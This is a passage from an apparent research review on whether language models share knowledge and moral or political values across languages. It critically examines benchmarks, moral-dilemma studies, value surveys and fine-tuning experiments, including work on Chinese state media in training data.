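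Chua and colleagues tested 15 models, and all of them did worse on mixed-language questions than on English ones. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, fell from 81.8% to 68.6%. The same models translated between these languages nearly as well as Google Translate, so poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation. Chua and colleagues call the shortfall a *cross-lingual knowledge barrier*, meaning that a model has trouble using what it learned in one language to answer in another.

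Two of their variations suggest that the mixed test also measures a tendency to avoid an option in a different language from the others, whether or not it is right. Scores fell furthest when they translated only the correct option and left everything else in English, and rose above the all-English level when they translated only one wrong option. This tendency could account for a good part of GPT-4's 13-point fall.

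In a second test, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on English text about Harry Potter and about invented authors. Afterwards the models answered best in English, which is consistent with a barrier to sharing knowledge between languages, but they had also answered best in English before the fine-tuning.

### Facts recorded in only one language

A cleaner test uses facts that a model could have learned in only one language. *ECLeKTic*, by Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), takes such facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. Gemini, Google's model, wrote a question from the opening sentences of each article. Human reviewers then removed questions of general knowledge, made the rest understandable to outsiders, and corrected the translations. That left 384 questions, each in 12 languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer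 is Tobias Meister, who has an article only in the German Wikipedia.

A model could learn a famous fact such as Australia's capital separately from Hebrew and German texts, so correct answers in both languages don't show that knowledge transferred between them. But a separate store of Hebrew knowledge should contain nothing about Tobias Meister, and a lucky guess is unlikely because the question is open-ended. If the model names him in Hebrew, the information almost certainly came from German text.

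That inference depends on Goldman and colleagues' assumption that if a language's Wikipedia has no article on a subject, its speakers seldom write about it elsewhere on the web. This seems reasonable for a German voice actor, but it will become less safe as developers add machine-translated text to their training data, since a translated German page could add information about Meister to the Hebrew data. A second set of questions drawn from widely read articles gave similar results, so the obscurity of the topics doesn't explain the difficulty.

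ECLeKTic reports an *overall* score, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in both the source language (German, for Meister) and the test language. It also reports a *transfer* score, which takes only the questions answered correctly in the source language and gives the share also answered correctly in the test language. Of the eight models tested in early 2025, GPT-4o had the highest transfer score, 67%, and Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall score, about 41%. Developers have since replaced both models. In the Qwen 2.5 family, transfer rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, then by only about 7 points as size increased another fivefold, although overall scores kept rising. Larger models mostly improved by answering more questions correctly in the source language, much as Qi and colleagues had found with BLOOM.

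Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash progressively stronger hints:

| What the prompt contained | Overall score | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 34.5% | 62.3% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% | 64.4% |
| The name of the source language | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| The title of the source article, in its own language | 47.4% | 75.8% |
| The relevant passage, in its own language | 94.3% | 96.0% |

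The last row shows that the model could read German and answer in Hebrew, so translation was not the main difficulty. The middle rows are the best evidence here for uneven access. The name of a language contains no information about voice actors, but it raised the transfer score by nearly 8 points, so the model must have held some facts that it failed to retrieve without help. The article title is a more ambiguous hint because it may narrow down the answer as well as help the model find it.

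*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* reports a larger gain on the same questions without giving the model a passage. Answering directly in the language of the question gave 38.4% accuracy, and the best of the methods that combined several lines of reasoning gave 59.3%. Some of that gain may come from making more attempts, but more attempts can't retrieve a fact the model doesn't hold.

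### One entity, two names

A fact about Paris is of little use in Tamil if the model doesn't connect the Tamil name with the city. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) tested this link in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* They took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ___", replaced only the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages, and compared the model's most likely completions with those for the original. If the model treats the two names as referring to the same thing, the completions should match. As a baseline, they also removed the name.

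The models did well in languages that resemble English but poorly in Tamil and Arabic. In several models, the Tamil and Arabic scores were close to the baseline, which means that the Tamil name for Paris did little more to steer the model towards the English completions than giving no name. Differences in script mattered most in two of the three types of model that Ai and colleagues examined, including the Llama 3 models, the type closest to current chat assistants. Neither increasing model size nor instruction tuning helped much. The largest Llama in the study had only 8 billion parameters, so a leading model might well pass this test today.

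Newer models still have trouble with names. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, gave questions from ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo to five open models from 2025 that reason before answering. They used a regression to control for the difficulty of the questions, the strength of the model and how well it reads each language. Models were 12 to 13 points more likely to answer correctly when the question was in the same script as the source language. After controlling for script, it made no significant difference whether the two languages belonged to the same family, or even whether they were the same language.

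If a model had a separate store of facts for each language, it should answer a question about Spain better in Spanish than in Italian, even after allowing for how well it reads the two. Bandarkar and colleagues found no reliable sign of such an advantage, which is some evidence against the separate-stores hypothesis. Accuracy seems to depend instead on whether the names in the question look the way they did in the training text.

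They tested that idea by starting the model's reasoning with the key name in its original spelling. For Qwen3-235B, accuracy on questions that crossed scripts rose from 26.0% to 28.6%, while accuracy on the others stayed at about 33%. A control with the same opening words but no name had almost no effect. Supplying the name closed a little over a third of the gap between the two groups, and the rest of the gap either has another cause or needs more than one name to close.

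### Whether the gap has narrowed by 2026

Old and new models are hard to compare because the usual measures of cross-lingual transfer change when a model simply learns more. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models released between 2024 and 2026, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemma 4. On a multiple-choice test, the gap between English and other languages was 2.7 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 6.4 for the largest. The small model's gap was narrower because it knew so little in English that its score had little room to fall in other languages, not because it transferred knowledge better.

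ECLeKTic's transfer score has a similar flaw. Suppose a model is equally accurate in German and Hebrew, answering a question correctly half the time in each. When its German answer is right, its Hebrew answer will be right only half the time, so its transfer score is 50%. A model that becomes more reliable in both languages will appear to transfer more.

Bajpai and colleagues instead put each question to a model ten times in each language and recorded how often it was right. They then fitted a straight line through zero:

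success rate in other languages = m × success rate in the source language

The slope m is their measure of transfer, where 1 means parity. On ECLeKTic, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b both had a slope of about 0.82, although the larger model scored 7 points higher in the other languages and had a transfer score of 61%, compared with 53.5% for the smaller one. At that slope, a model that always gets a fact right in the fact's source language gets it right about four times in five in other languages, which is a considerably milder problem than the transfer scores suggest.

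Bajpai and colleagues report that the gap by this measure has clearly narrowed over time, and they describe transfer as nearly solved on two of their three tests. One of the two consists of mathematics problems and the other of multiple-choice questions that call for reasoning and general concepts, so neither depends much on facts that only one language community writes about. The third test, ECLeKTic, does depend on such facts, and they do not describe transfer on it as nearly solved. They also found that, within a model family, transfer improves more slowly with size than raw scores suggest, so much of the progress may have come from better training. The study does not cover models released since June 2026.

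Four open models from 2025, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, still gave inconsistent answers to ordinary factual questions across languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled 10 answers at each of two randomness settings and varied the wording, which guards against some of the false alarms that affected early studies. It still describes the models' multilingual factual behaviour as "systematically unstable".

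Many assistants now search the web before they answer, so their answers can differ between languages for reasons unrelated to stored knowledge. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a pair of Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language. They kept only facts that were too recent for a model to have learned and that it couldn't supply unaided. When the English article merely lacked the fact, the proprietary models generally found it in the other article, whether the question was in English or the other language. Three small open models did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English.

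However, when Ki and colleagues put a conflicting version of the fact in the English article, the models' answers tended to match the article in the language of the question. A model that had stored neither date could give a Korean user and an American user different dates for the same event. To study the knowledge stored in a model through a commercial assistant, researchers have to switch off search first.

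### Absent facts and unreachable ones

When a model can't name Tobias Meister in Hebrew, it may have a separate store of Hebrew facts that doesn't include him, or it may fail to retrieve him from a store that all languages share. Hints, original spellings and repeated attempts all recover some missing facts, and Piratla and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to scatter around the right one. So in a fair share of failures, the model could have retrieved the fact, and uneven access is the better explanation.

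The remaining failures are harder to interpret. Even with the article title in the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash missed about a quarter of the facts that it got right in the source language. These facts may have been unavailable in the other languages, but no number of failed questions can show this, because a better hint might still retrieve them. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore uses a simple classifier to test whether a model's internal states separate true claims from false ones before the model gives its verdict.

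Correct answers also don't show whether a model stores a fact once or separately for each language. A model that names Tobias Meister in Hebrew as the actor who dubbed Brad Pitt may be using the record it formed from German text. Or it may have formed a second record during pretraining, as its German and Hebrew representations of films and actors grew closer together, and this record could now be independent of the first. Both arrangements give the same answer to every question, but changing the German record to name another actor would distinguish them. The Hebrew answer would also change if the model had one record, but would still be Meister if it had two.

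## Moral dilemmas and value surveys in many languages

Moral questions have no answer key, so most researchers compare a model's judgments with people's. A few compare its judgments across languages, which tests more directly whether the model draws on one shared set of values in those languages.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), the largest early study, took the first approach. It tested 19 models in more than 100 languages on trolley problems, in which someone must choose who dies when a runaway vehicle can't spare everyone. It then compared the models' choices with 40 million human responses from over 200 countries. Most models matched human preferences poorly, but they did about as well in languages with little training data as in languages with a lot. This is weak evidence that a model's moral judgments are consistent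 across languages, because a model can be equally far from human opinion in two languages while leaning in opposite directions.

### Different verdicts, similar reasons

A more recent study, *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), found a large gap between languages. Farid, Lin and colleagues tested 13 open models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They machine-translated two English datasets, MoralExceptQA and the much larger ETHICS, and one Chinese dataset, CMoralEval, into the other languages. A fourth dataset, UniMoral, needed no translation because its makers collected dilemmas and human judgments separately in each of the six languages.

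The models had to reason step by step in the prompt language and then give a verdict. Farid and colleagues scored the verdicts against the human ones with weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken verdicts of each kind. On UniMoral, the average was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. English also led on the English datasets, as expected, but Russian led on the Chinese dataset, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

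The explanations varied much less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B rate how far the explanations by Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average score, drew on each of ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall welfare, received the most weight in five languages (38% to 56%). In Hindi, the top theory was deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, with 38%. The explanations also followed much the same steps in every language, such as identifying the problem and applying a principle.

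The verdicts also did not follow the values of the people who speak each language. UniMoral includes a moral profile of its human annotators, and their concern for care and avoiding harm, often described as the most widely shared moral value, did not significantly predict the models' choices in any of the six languages.

Farid and colleagues conclude that the models apply shared moral abstractions, largely Western ones, and that changing the language changes the verdict without making it reflect the values of that language's speakers. On this view, a model has one set of moral concepts and applies it unevenly across languages.

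Farid and colleagues also searched the public training text of OLMo-2-32B, a newer model in the same family as OLMo-7B, for exact phrases from the model's answers. Only about 3% of the text of its English answers matched. Among the matching web pages that could be identified, about 97% of those for English answers were in English, and 89% of those for Chinese answers were in Chinese. Farid and colleagues infer that similar reasoning can arise from different texts. However, a search for an exact Chinese phrase will nearly always find Chinese text, wherever the model learned the idea behind it. The most frequent match for the Chinese answers was an essay-writing service's article about self-interested executives. Farid and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused a judgment.

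### Problems with the scores

The F1 scores measure a model's agreement with human annotators, not its consistency across languages. If the English and Russian annotators disagreed, a model could give the same verdict on every dilemma in both languages and still score higher in English.

Farid and colleagues also report that on UniMoral, verdicts in any two of English, Spanish and Russian differed only 9% to 13% of the time. If the dilemmas and human verdicts were the same in all three languages, a model's accuracy could not differ between them by more than 13 percentage points. Yet the F1 for English is 18 points above the F1 for Russian. F1 and accuracy aren't identical, but the mismatch suggests that part of the gap comes from the human labels or from replies without a usable verdict. It is also unclear whether UniMoral's dilemmas match across languages, and if they don't, comparing verdicts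 item by item means little.

The translated datasets allow a safer comparison because they contain the same dilemmas in every language. On the datasets translated from English, verdicts in English differed from those in Spanish 18% of the time, Russian 20% and Chinese 21%. On the one translated from Chinese, Chinese and English verdicts differed least, at 18%. The models therefore gave the same verdict about four times in five in these comparisons. Some of that agreement is chance, and some of the disagreement may come from wording alone, because Farid and colleagues used only one prompt template per dataset and language.

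The Hindi average of 0.32 is too low to reflect a distinct moral outlook, and probably too low to reflect poor Hindi. On a choice between two verdicts, random guessing would score about 0.5. A model that always gives the same verdict scores 0.33 if the right answers are evenly split, and less if its favourite is usually wrong. Unreadable replies would lower the score further. Results for Qwen3.5-27B, the model whose explanations Farid and colleagues analysed, also vary wildly from test to test:

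| Test | F1 in English | F1 in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS: justice | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| ETHICS: everyday morality | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| ETHICS: character traits | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| ETHICS: overall welfare | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| ETHICS: duties | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| MoralExceptQA | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| CMoralEval | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| UniMoral | 0.90 | 0.34 |

The score of 0.13 on duties looks more like a fault in the Hindi prompt or in the program that extracted the answers than a failure to understand Hindi, since a model that couldn't follow Hindi would not score 0.93 on questions of justice. Two of the Llama models did about as well in Hindi as in English on UniMoral (0.79 against 0.77, and 0.70 against 0.72), so the dilemmas themselves didn't cause the low scores. Weak Hindi may still explain some of them, particularly among the smallest models.

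Some disagreements between languages have little to do with values, as one of the paper's examples shows. A person usually exercises with a trainer but has stopped because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. In Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, the model accepted this as a reasonable excuse. In Arabic, it rejected the excuse on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train people effectively, so continuing with her was pointless, which would be a reason to accept the excuse. The Hindi reply contained no readable verdict.

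The evidence for shared reasons also has problems. One model wrote the explanations and another rated them, and humans checked only 40, 20 in English and 20 in Hindi. A more serious problem is that the prompts often specified which theory to use. The Hindi prompt for the welfare questions, for example, begins by describing the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics. Judging by the paper's item counts, about three quarters of all the questions come from ETHICS, most of whose parts are built around a named theory, and under 1% come from UniMoral. The theory ratings count every item equally, so the common framework may partly result from the instructions in the prompts. A fairer test would use only natively written dilemmas and prompts that name no theory.

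### Input language and reasoning language

Most studies, including this one, change the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning together, so a different verdict in Chinese could come from how the model reads a Chinese dilemma or from how it reasons in Chinese. Li, Kang and De Bie separate these two effects in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026).

The dataset contains 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose users decide whether the person telling the story acted wrongly, and another 1,048 adapted from CMoralEval into the same form. Each story exists in English and Chinese. A system prompt described the model as a native speaker of one of these languages who thinks only in that language. Combining story language with reasoning language gives four conditions, two of which are mismatched, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning. Nine models completed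 all four.

The design is easiest to follow with one model. These are the shares of Reddit storytellers that Ernie 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, judged to be in the wrong:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Story in Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |

An ordinary test compares only the all-English and all-Chinese cells and finds a fall of 24 points with no way of telling what caused it. The other two cells supply the answer. Each effect is the average size of the change when one language changes and the other stays fixed:

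effect of reasoning language = (|33.7 − 54.9| + |30.9 − 57.4|) ÷ 2 = 23.9 points

effect of input language = (|57.4 − 54.9| + |30.9 − 33.7|) ÷ 2 = 2.7 points

Nearly all of Ernie's change therefore comes from the instruction about reasoning, which makes it an extreme case. Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report average effects of 7.2 points for reasoning language and 3.5 for input language on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.9 and 3.3 on the Chinese ones. They describe this as roughly twice the variance, but the figures are changes in the rate of condemnation, not variances. When they repeated the Reddit test using Google Translate, the ratio of the reasoning effect to the input effect was 2.3. Most of that difference came from Ernie, DeepSeek and Nemotron, and in five of the eight models tested, the reasoning effect was at most 15% larger than the input effect.

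The exact ratio is uncertain for another reason. Recalculating both effects from the condemnation rates in the paper's appendix gives about 11 and 7 points on the Reddit dilemmas, and about 6 and 2 on the Chinese ones. Two of the appendix tables also contradict each other. One shows that changing only the reasoning language moves Grok 4's condemnation rate on Reddit dilemmas by more than 19 points, while the other shows the same change altering 12% of its verdicts, and a rate can't move by more than the share of verdicts that change. Reasoning language still has the larger average effect in every version of the numbers.

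That advantage disappears when one counts individual verdicts. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of either the story or the reasoning altered about 18% of verdicts on average. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story's language altered 16% and changing the reasoning language altered 13%. The two kinds of change differ mainly in direction. Changing the story's language made some verdicts harsher and others more lenient, so the changes partly offset each other in the overall condemnation rate. Reasoning in Chinese tended to make verdicts more lenient.

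Changes in both directions could come from uneven access to a shared core. Some of them might also appear if the story were reworded in English, which Li and colleagues did not test, and each verdict comes from a single run. But a shift in one direction needs a cause that affects many stories at once, such as a different threshold for blame.

Li and colleagues found some evidence that models apply a different threshold for moral judgment in different languages. They had five models rate each story for considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority, then used regression to estimate how much each consideration influenced a model's verdicts. The order of importance stayed much the same in every language condition, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The models' general severity changed most.

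This is some of the best evidence that part of moral judgment is shared across languages, but it is not conclusive. Much of the moral writing in any language is about harm, so a model that stored moral knowledge separately for two languages might still rank the same considerations highly in both.

### What the reasoning instruction changes

It isn't clear that the language of the reasoning causes the leniency. Reasoning in Chinese used about a quarter as many characters as reasoning in English. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, but lenient verdicts also tended to come with shorter explanations, so the leniency may come from less reasoning instead.

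The instruction also gives the model a role by describing it as a native speaker. On Chinese-origin dilemmas presented in Chinese, Ernie never followed the instruction to reason in English, but the instruction still raised its condemnation rate from 31.5% to 43.6%. The language of its reasoning can't explain this increase, so the role probably does.

In a test with 30 stories, Li and colleagues tried to stop three models from role-playing by telling them to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50% to 37% in Ernie, from 29% to 25% in Qwen and from 12% to 8% in Claude. For Qwen and Claude, the drop is about one verdict each. The instruction may help a little, but the test is too small to establish how much of the difference between languages comes from role-playing.

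The models' explanations sometimes suggest that they are inferring the user's country. In one Reddit story, a couple who lost their home to medical debts is staying with relatives, who ask them to stop showering together. In English, a model sided with the couple on the grounds that a quiet shower harmed nobody. In Chinese, it sided with the relatives and explained that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture, although the original post doesn't mention China. A single store shared across languages could produce both answers if the model used the language to infer the country.

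### Survey questions about values

Moral dilemmas mix values with the details of a story, so a misread detail can look like a moral difference. Survey questions are shorter, and some come with professional translations. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) assembled human-translated questions from the European Values Study in eight European languages. They gave a selection to more than thirty models, varying the order of the answers, the symbols labelling them and the last character of the prompt.

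The paper's title contrasts a *polyglot*, which has one set of opinions for every language, with a *multitude*, which has a separate set for each. The results fit neither description. Larger, instruction-tuned models were more consistent overall. On some questions, every model gave the same answer in every language, while on others the answers differed. All the models that answered steadily still gave language-specific answers, but only to certain questions.

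These models answered consistently when the format varied, so language is a likely cause of the differences. But if the models had a separate store for each language, their answers should differ on a wide range of contested questions, not just on certain ones.

Labat and colleagues suggest that preference fine-tuning may affect answers to some questions but not others, and they call for further work. Developers plausibly train models to handle certain sensitive topics in a particular way, and this training may carry over to some languages better than to others. But fine-tuning may also reveal existing differences. Models without it answer less consistently, and this noise could hide a language-specific opinion acquired in pretraining.

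The Argument, an online magazine, compared models' answers to World Values Survey questions with the public's answers. It found that models tend to give liberal, secular answers even in languages whose typical speakers hold other views. One question was whether people who dress or identify as the opposite sex deserve the same treatment as anyone else. Models often refused to answer, but when they did answer, they typically agreed strongly. Only 12% of people in the survey strongly agreed.

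This counts against the simplest version of the separate-stores view, in which the Arabic part of a model has the opinions of Arabic speakers. It is weaker evidence against a version in which each language's store reflects what people write in that language, since people who write online don't represent the whole public. Fine-tuning could also have taught the model to give liberal answers that hide what it learned before. The refusals were more common in English and French than in other languages, so at least one response habit varies with the language.

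### Tests of leading models in 2026

These differences persist in newer commercial models. A forum post, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, describes a test of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each developer. The models scored sensitive topics from 0 to 100 by "how important and positive they are for society". Each model scored each topic 20 times in each of four languages.

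Arabic prompts shifted scores in broadly the same direction across models. Homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion generally scored lower in Arabic, while religion, Islam and Christianity scored higher. Gender equality, democracy and free speech changed less. The spread between languages was modest, with an average standard deviation of 6.9 points for Opus 4.6, 6.0 for GPT-5.4 and 4.2 for each of the smaller models. The difference between large and small models was not statistically significant.

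The wording of the question may have produced some of this. "Society" is ambiguous, and in an Arabic prompt it could reasonably mean an Arab society. If the model interpreted it that way, the lower scores are predictions about how people there would view the topic. This explanation fits the Arabic results better than the Chinese ones, because both large models gave relatively high scores for homosexuality when prompted in Chinese. The author lists other limitations: imperfect translation, few topics, few languages and a single number for each judgment.

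Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly every topic a score between about 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused to answer in all 20 samples. The stable scores may reflect a habit of giving safe, middling answers rather than consistent judgments.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) is the best of the newer tests for this question, and it varies the user's country as well as the language. It gave Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 personal dilemmas about things such as marriage and authority at work, and measured whether their advice was individualist (favouring the person's own wishes) or collectivist (favouring family and group). When the prompt was in the user's native language, Claude's advice became more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice depended on the country the user named and not on the language.

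The GPT-5.4 result is compatible with the forum test, in which the same model's scores varied with the language. The forum prompts did not state a country, so the language was the model's main clue to who was asking. Once the user names a country, the language adds nothing, as one would expect if the languages shared a single store. The two tests measured different things, though, so their agreement is only suggestive. The GPT-5.4 result also contrasts with Resck and colleagues' finding that, in smaller open models, naming a country barely reduced the differences between languages.

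Real conversations are harder to interpret. Anthropic, which develops Claude, analysed 309,815 conversations in which users gave one of three Claude models a subjective task. The sample covered the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each model in each language. Anthropic grouped the values Claude expressed and placed them on a few scales, such as warmth to rigour.

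The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the differences between languages were systematic, but the four scales captured only about 15% of the residual variation in expressed values. Hindi and Russian speakers may also want different things from Claude, and a warm reply to a request for comfort is weak evidence that the language caused the warmth. This kind of study can show that users get different treatment, which matters to them whatever the cause. Studying the model's stored values would require asking the same question in each language, which this kind of study can't do.

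### The foreign-language effect in people

Some of people's moral judgments also change with the language they are using. Li and colleagues compare their results with this *foreign-language effect*, which Costa, Foucart and colleagues reported in *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014). Bilingual people who consider a dilemma in a foreign language often make more utilitarian choices, such as accepting harm to one person to save several. Researchers still debate the cause. A foreign language may stir less emotion, or it may make people think more carefully.

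Bilingual people can give different moral verdicts in their two languages. The usual explanations assume that a person has one set of moral convictions but feels or applies them more or less strongly depending on the language. Different verdicts from a model therefore aren't enough to show that it stores separate moral beliefs for each language.

The comparison shouldn't be taken much further. In people, the effect depends on which language is foreign to them, so a native Chinese speaker and a native English speaker should shift in opposite directions when both move from English to Chinese. But in Li and colleagues' study, four of the five Chinese-made models became more lenient on the Reddit dilemmas in the all-Chinese condition, as did most of the Western ones. Chinese-made models may have learned so much from English text that neither language is foreign to them in the human sense. The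 models also shifted towards excusing people, which isn't the same as accepting one death to prevent several.

The language effects in Claude and Gemini are the strongest candidates for an effect of separate stores, because they appeared in a test that also stated the user's country. But in users' native languages, Claude became more collectivist and Gemini more individualist. Both developers presumably trained on much of the same public web, so separate stores formed from that text should have moved the two models in the same direction. A difference between the developers is a more likely cause, and fine-tuning is the obvious candidate.

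## Experiments that train a model in one language and test it in others

Training experiments can test whether new content carries over from one language to another, because the researchers know what they changed and in which language. To isolate how much carries over, they also need a control model trained on neutral text and tested in the same languages. None of the main studies fully meets this standard, and the studies of survey values fall further short than those of political opinion.

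### Fine-tuning and survey values

*The Echoes of Multilinguality* (Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova, 2024) is an early attempt at this kind of experiment. It traces how a model's cultural values shift when it is fine-tuned on ordinary text collections, including the Bible and news, and it measures those values with the World Values Survey. The collections contain the same passages in many languages, so a researcher can change the training language without changing the content.

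Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) write in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* that such training may add cultural signals to a model but often fails to move its values towards a chosen culture in a controlled way. If a model's survey answers change after training on Welsh text, the change alone doesn't show that the model acquired Welsh values, because training on almost anything changes the answers.

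Liu and colleagues tried to produce a more controlled shift. They had Llama 3.1 70B write both sides of everyday conversations set in China, Germany, Japan, Mexico or the United Kingdom, such as a tourist asking a security guard for directions in a shopping mall. Filtering left 509 conversations, all in English, totaling roughly 250,000 words. They fine-tuned seven smaller models on them, both to continue the conversation and to explain what each speaker intended, including any cultural expectation behind a remark.

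For the test, each model answered 44 survey questions about social values while playing 1,000 real respondents per country, whose demographic details stood in the prompt. Liu and colleagues compared the model's answers with the public's using Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one question, it is

D = Σ P(k) × ln(P(k) ÷ Q(k))

where P(k) is the share of the model's answers that choose option k and Q(k) is the share of the public's. If the model splits 80–20 on a question that divides the public 50–50, D is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or 0.19. Identical splits give 0.

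In English, the average divergence of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.601 to 0.511, the largest improvement of any model. Its answers matched the individual respondent's 39.7% of the time, up from 31.6%. Qwen2.5 7B started much closer to the public, at 0.482, and ended slightly further away, at 0.488.

GPT-4 then translated the questions into Chinese, German, Japanese and Spanish. The six multilingual models moved closer to the survey in these languages as well, although they had been trained only on English conversations. The Llama models gained more than the Qwen models.

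The result for Qwen2.5 7B casts doubt on the idea that values spread from English. On the translated questions, its accuracy rose by about 1.4 points and its divergence fell by 0.0145. In English, on the same four countries, its divergence rose by 0.0024. Carry-over would be −0.0145 ÷ 0.0024, or about −6, which is not meaningful because the English answers did not improve. If the conversations had taught the model new values that then spread to other languages, its English divergence should have fallen too.

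A change in answering habits may explain this better. Liu and colleagues count every refusal as a mismatch with the survey, so a model that refuses less often in Chinese after training will score better even if its values stay the same. The prompts also told the model whom to imitate, so a better score may mean that the model has become better at imitating a Mexican or Japanese respondent, while its default answers haven't changed.

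Liu and colleagues ran a good control in English. Training Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems in the same format improved its scores only an eighth to a fifth as much as training on the social scenes did. Training on conversations about cultural facts, such as festivals and dishes, didn't help. Something in the social scenes therefore mattered for Llama. But the control scores are for English questions, so they can't rule out a change in answering habits on the translated ones.

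Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, give a reason to take that possibility seriously. They trained a separate LoRA add-on for each of ten cultures, using survey answers from that culture, then tested every add-on on detecting offensive texts from all ten. If the training had taught cultural values, each add-on should have done best on texts from its own culture, but the instruction-tuned Llama showed no such pattern. Its share of unusable replies did fall, from 21.2% to 10.8%, apparently because the survey training had taught it to follow instructions better, whichever culture the answers came from.

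To measure this, Adilazuarda and colleagues divided each add-on's score on its own culture by the best score any add-on achieved on that culture, then averaged the results. The average was 0.76 for Llama and 0.92 for Qwen. But ten identical add-ons would score 1, the maximum, so Qwen's high average may mean only that the training hardly distinguished the cultures.

### A Sinhala and English experiment

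In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) report scores in English and in Sinhala, the most widely spoken language of Sri Lanka, before and after training. They surveyed 205 Sri Lankans and kept 40 values that a majority endorsed. They then built short scenarios from local news, each with an explanation of how it reflects one of these values. The training set had about 120,000 examples in English and machine-translated Sinhala, plus 50,000 general Sinhala instructions.

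The test has 1,000 items in each language. The model receives two statements and selects the first, the second, both or neither as justifiable.

| Base model and method | English accuracy | Sinhala accuracy | Unusable replies, both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all weights trained | 72.9% → 92.5% | 49.1% → 80.1% | 18.2% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 72.9% → 73.9% | 49.1% → 84.1% | 18.2% → 0.65% |
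| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 72.6% → 73.6% | 56.3% → 73.5% | 13.75% → 1.2% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, LoRA | 81.3% → 73.0% | 65.5% → 40.8% | 0.1% → 0.1% |

These scores can't be used to measure how much learning carries over from one language to the other, because the training data contained both. The LoRA version of Qwen3.5-4B gained 35 points in Sinhala and one in English. This gap may not reflect separate stores of knowledge for each language, since the general instructions were all in Sinhala and may just have taught the model to answer properly in that language.

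If unusable replies count as errors, Qwen3.5-9B was right in 64.5% of cases before training and 73.6% after. Among usable replies alone, it was right in 74.8% before training and 74.5% after. Its whole improvement may therefore come from giving usable replies more often. For the fully trained Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy among usable replies still rose, from about 75% to 86%.

Aya-Expanse lost 25 points in Sinhala after the same kind of training, but it gave the best English explanations of any model when Muthugala and colleagues asked for free text. They suggest that it learned the training task, writing explanations, and that this didn't help it choose between labels. A multiple-choice survey could make such a model appear to have lost values that it can still explain in prose.

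### Further training on Chinese state media

The best evidence on opinions comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which examines whether governments that control their media also influence language models through the training data. Its six studies include an experiment in which a model learned political content in Chinese and then answered in other languages.

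The researchers first checked whether state-written text reaches training data. They gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for overlapping passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages. About 3.1 million pages (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this text.

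Commercial developers rarely disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether GPT and Claude models had memorised phrases typical of Chinese state media. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases and checked whether they could complete the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

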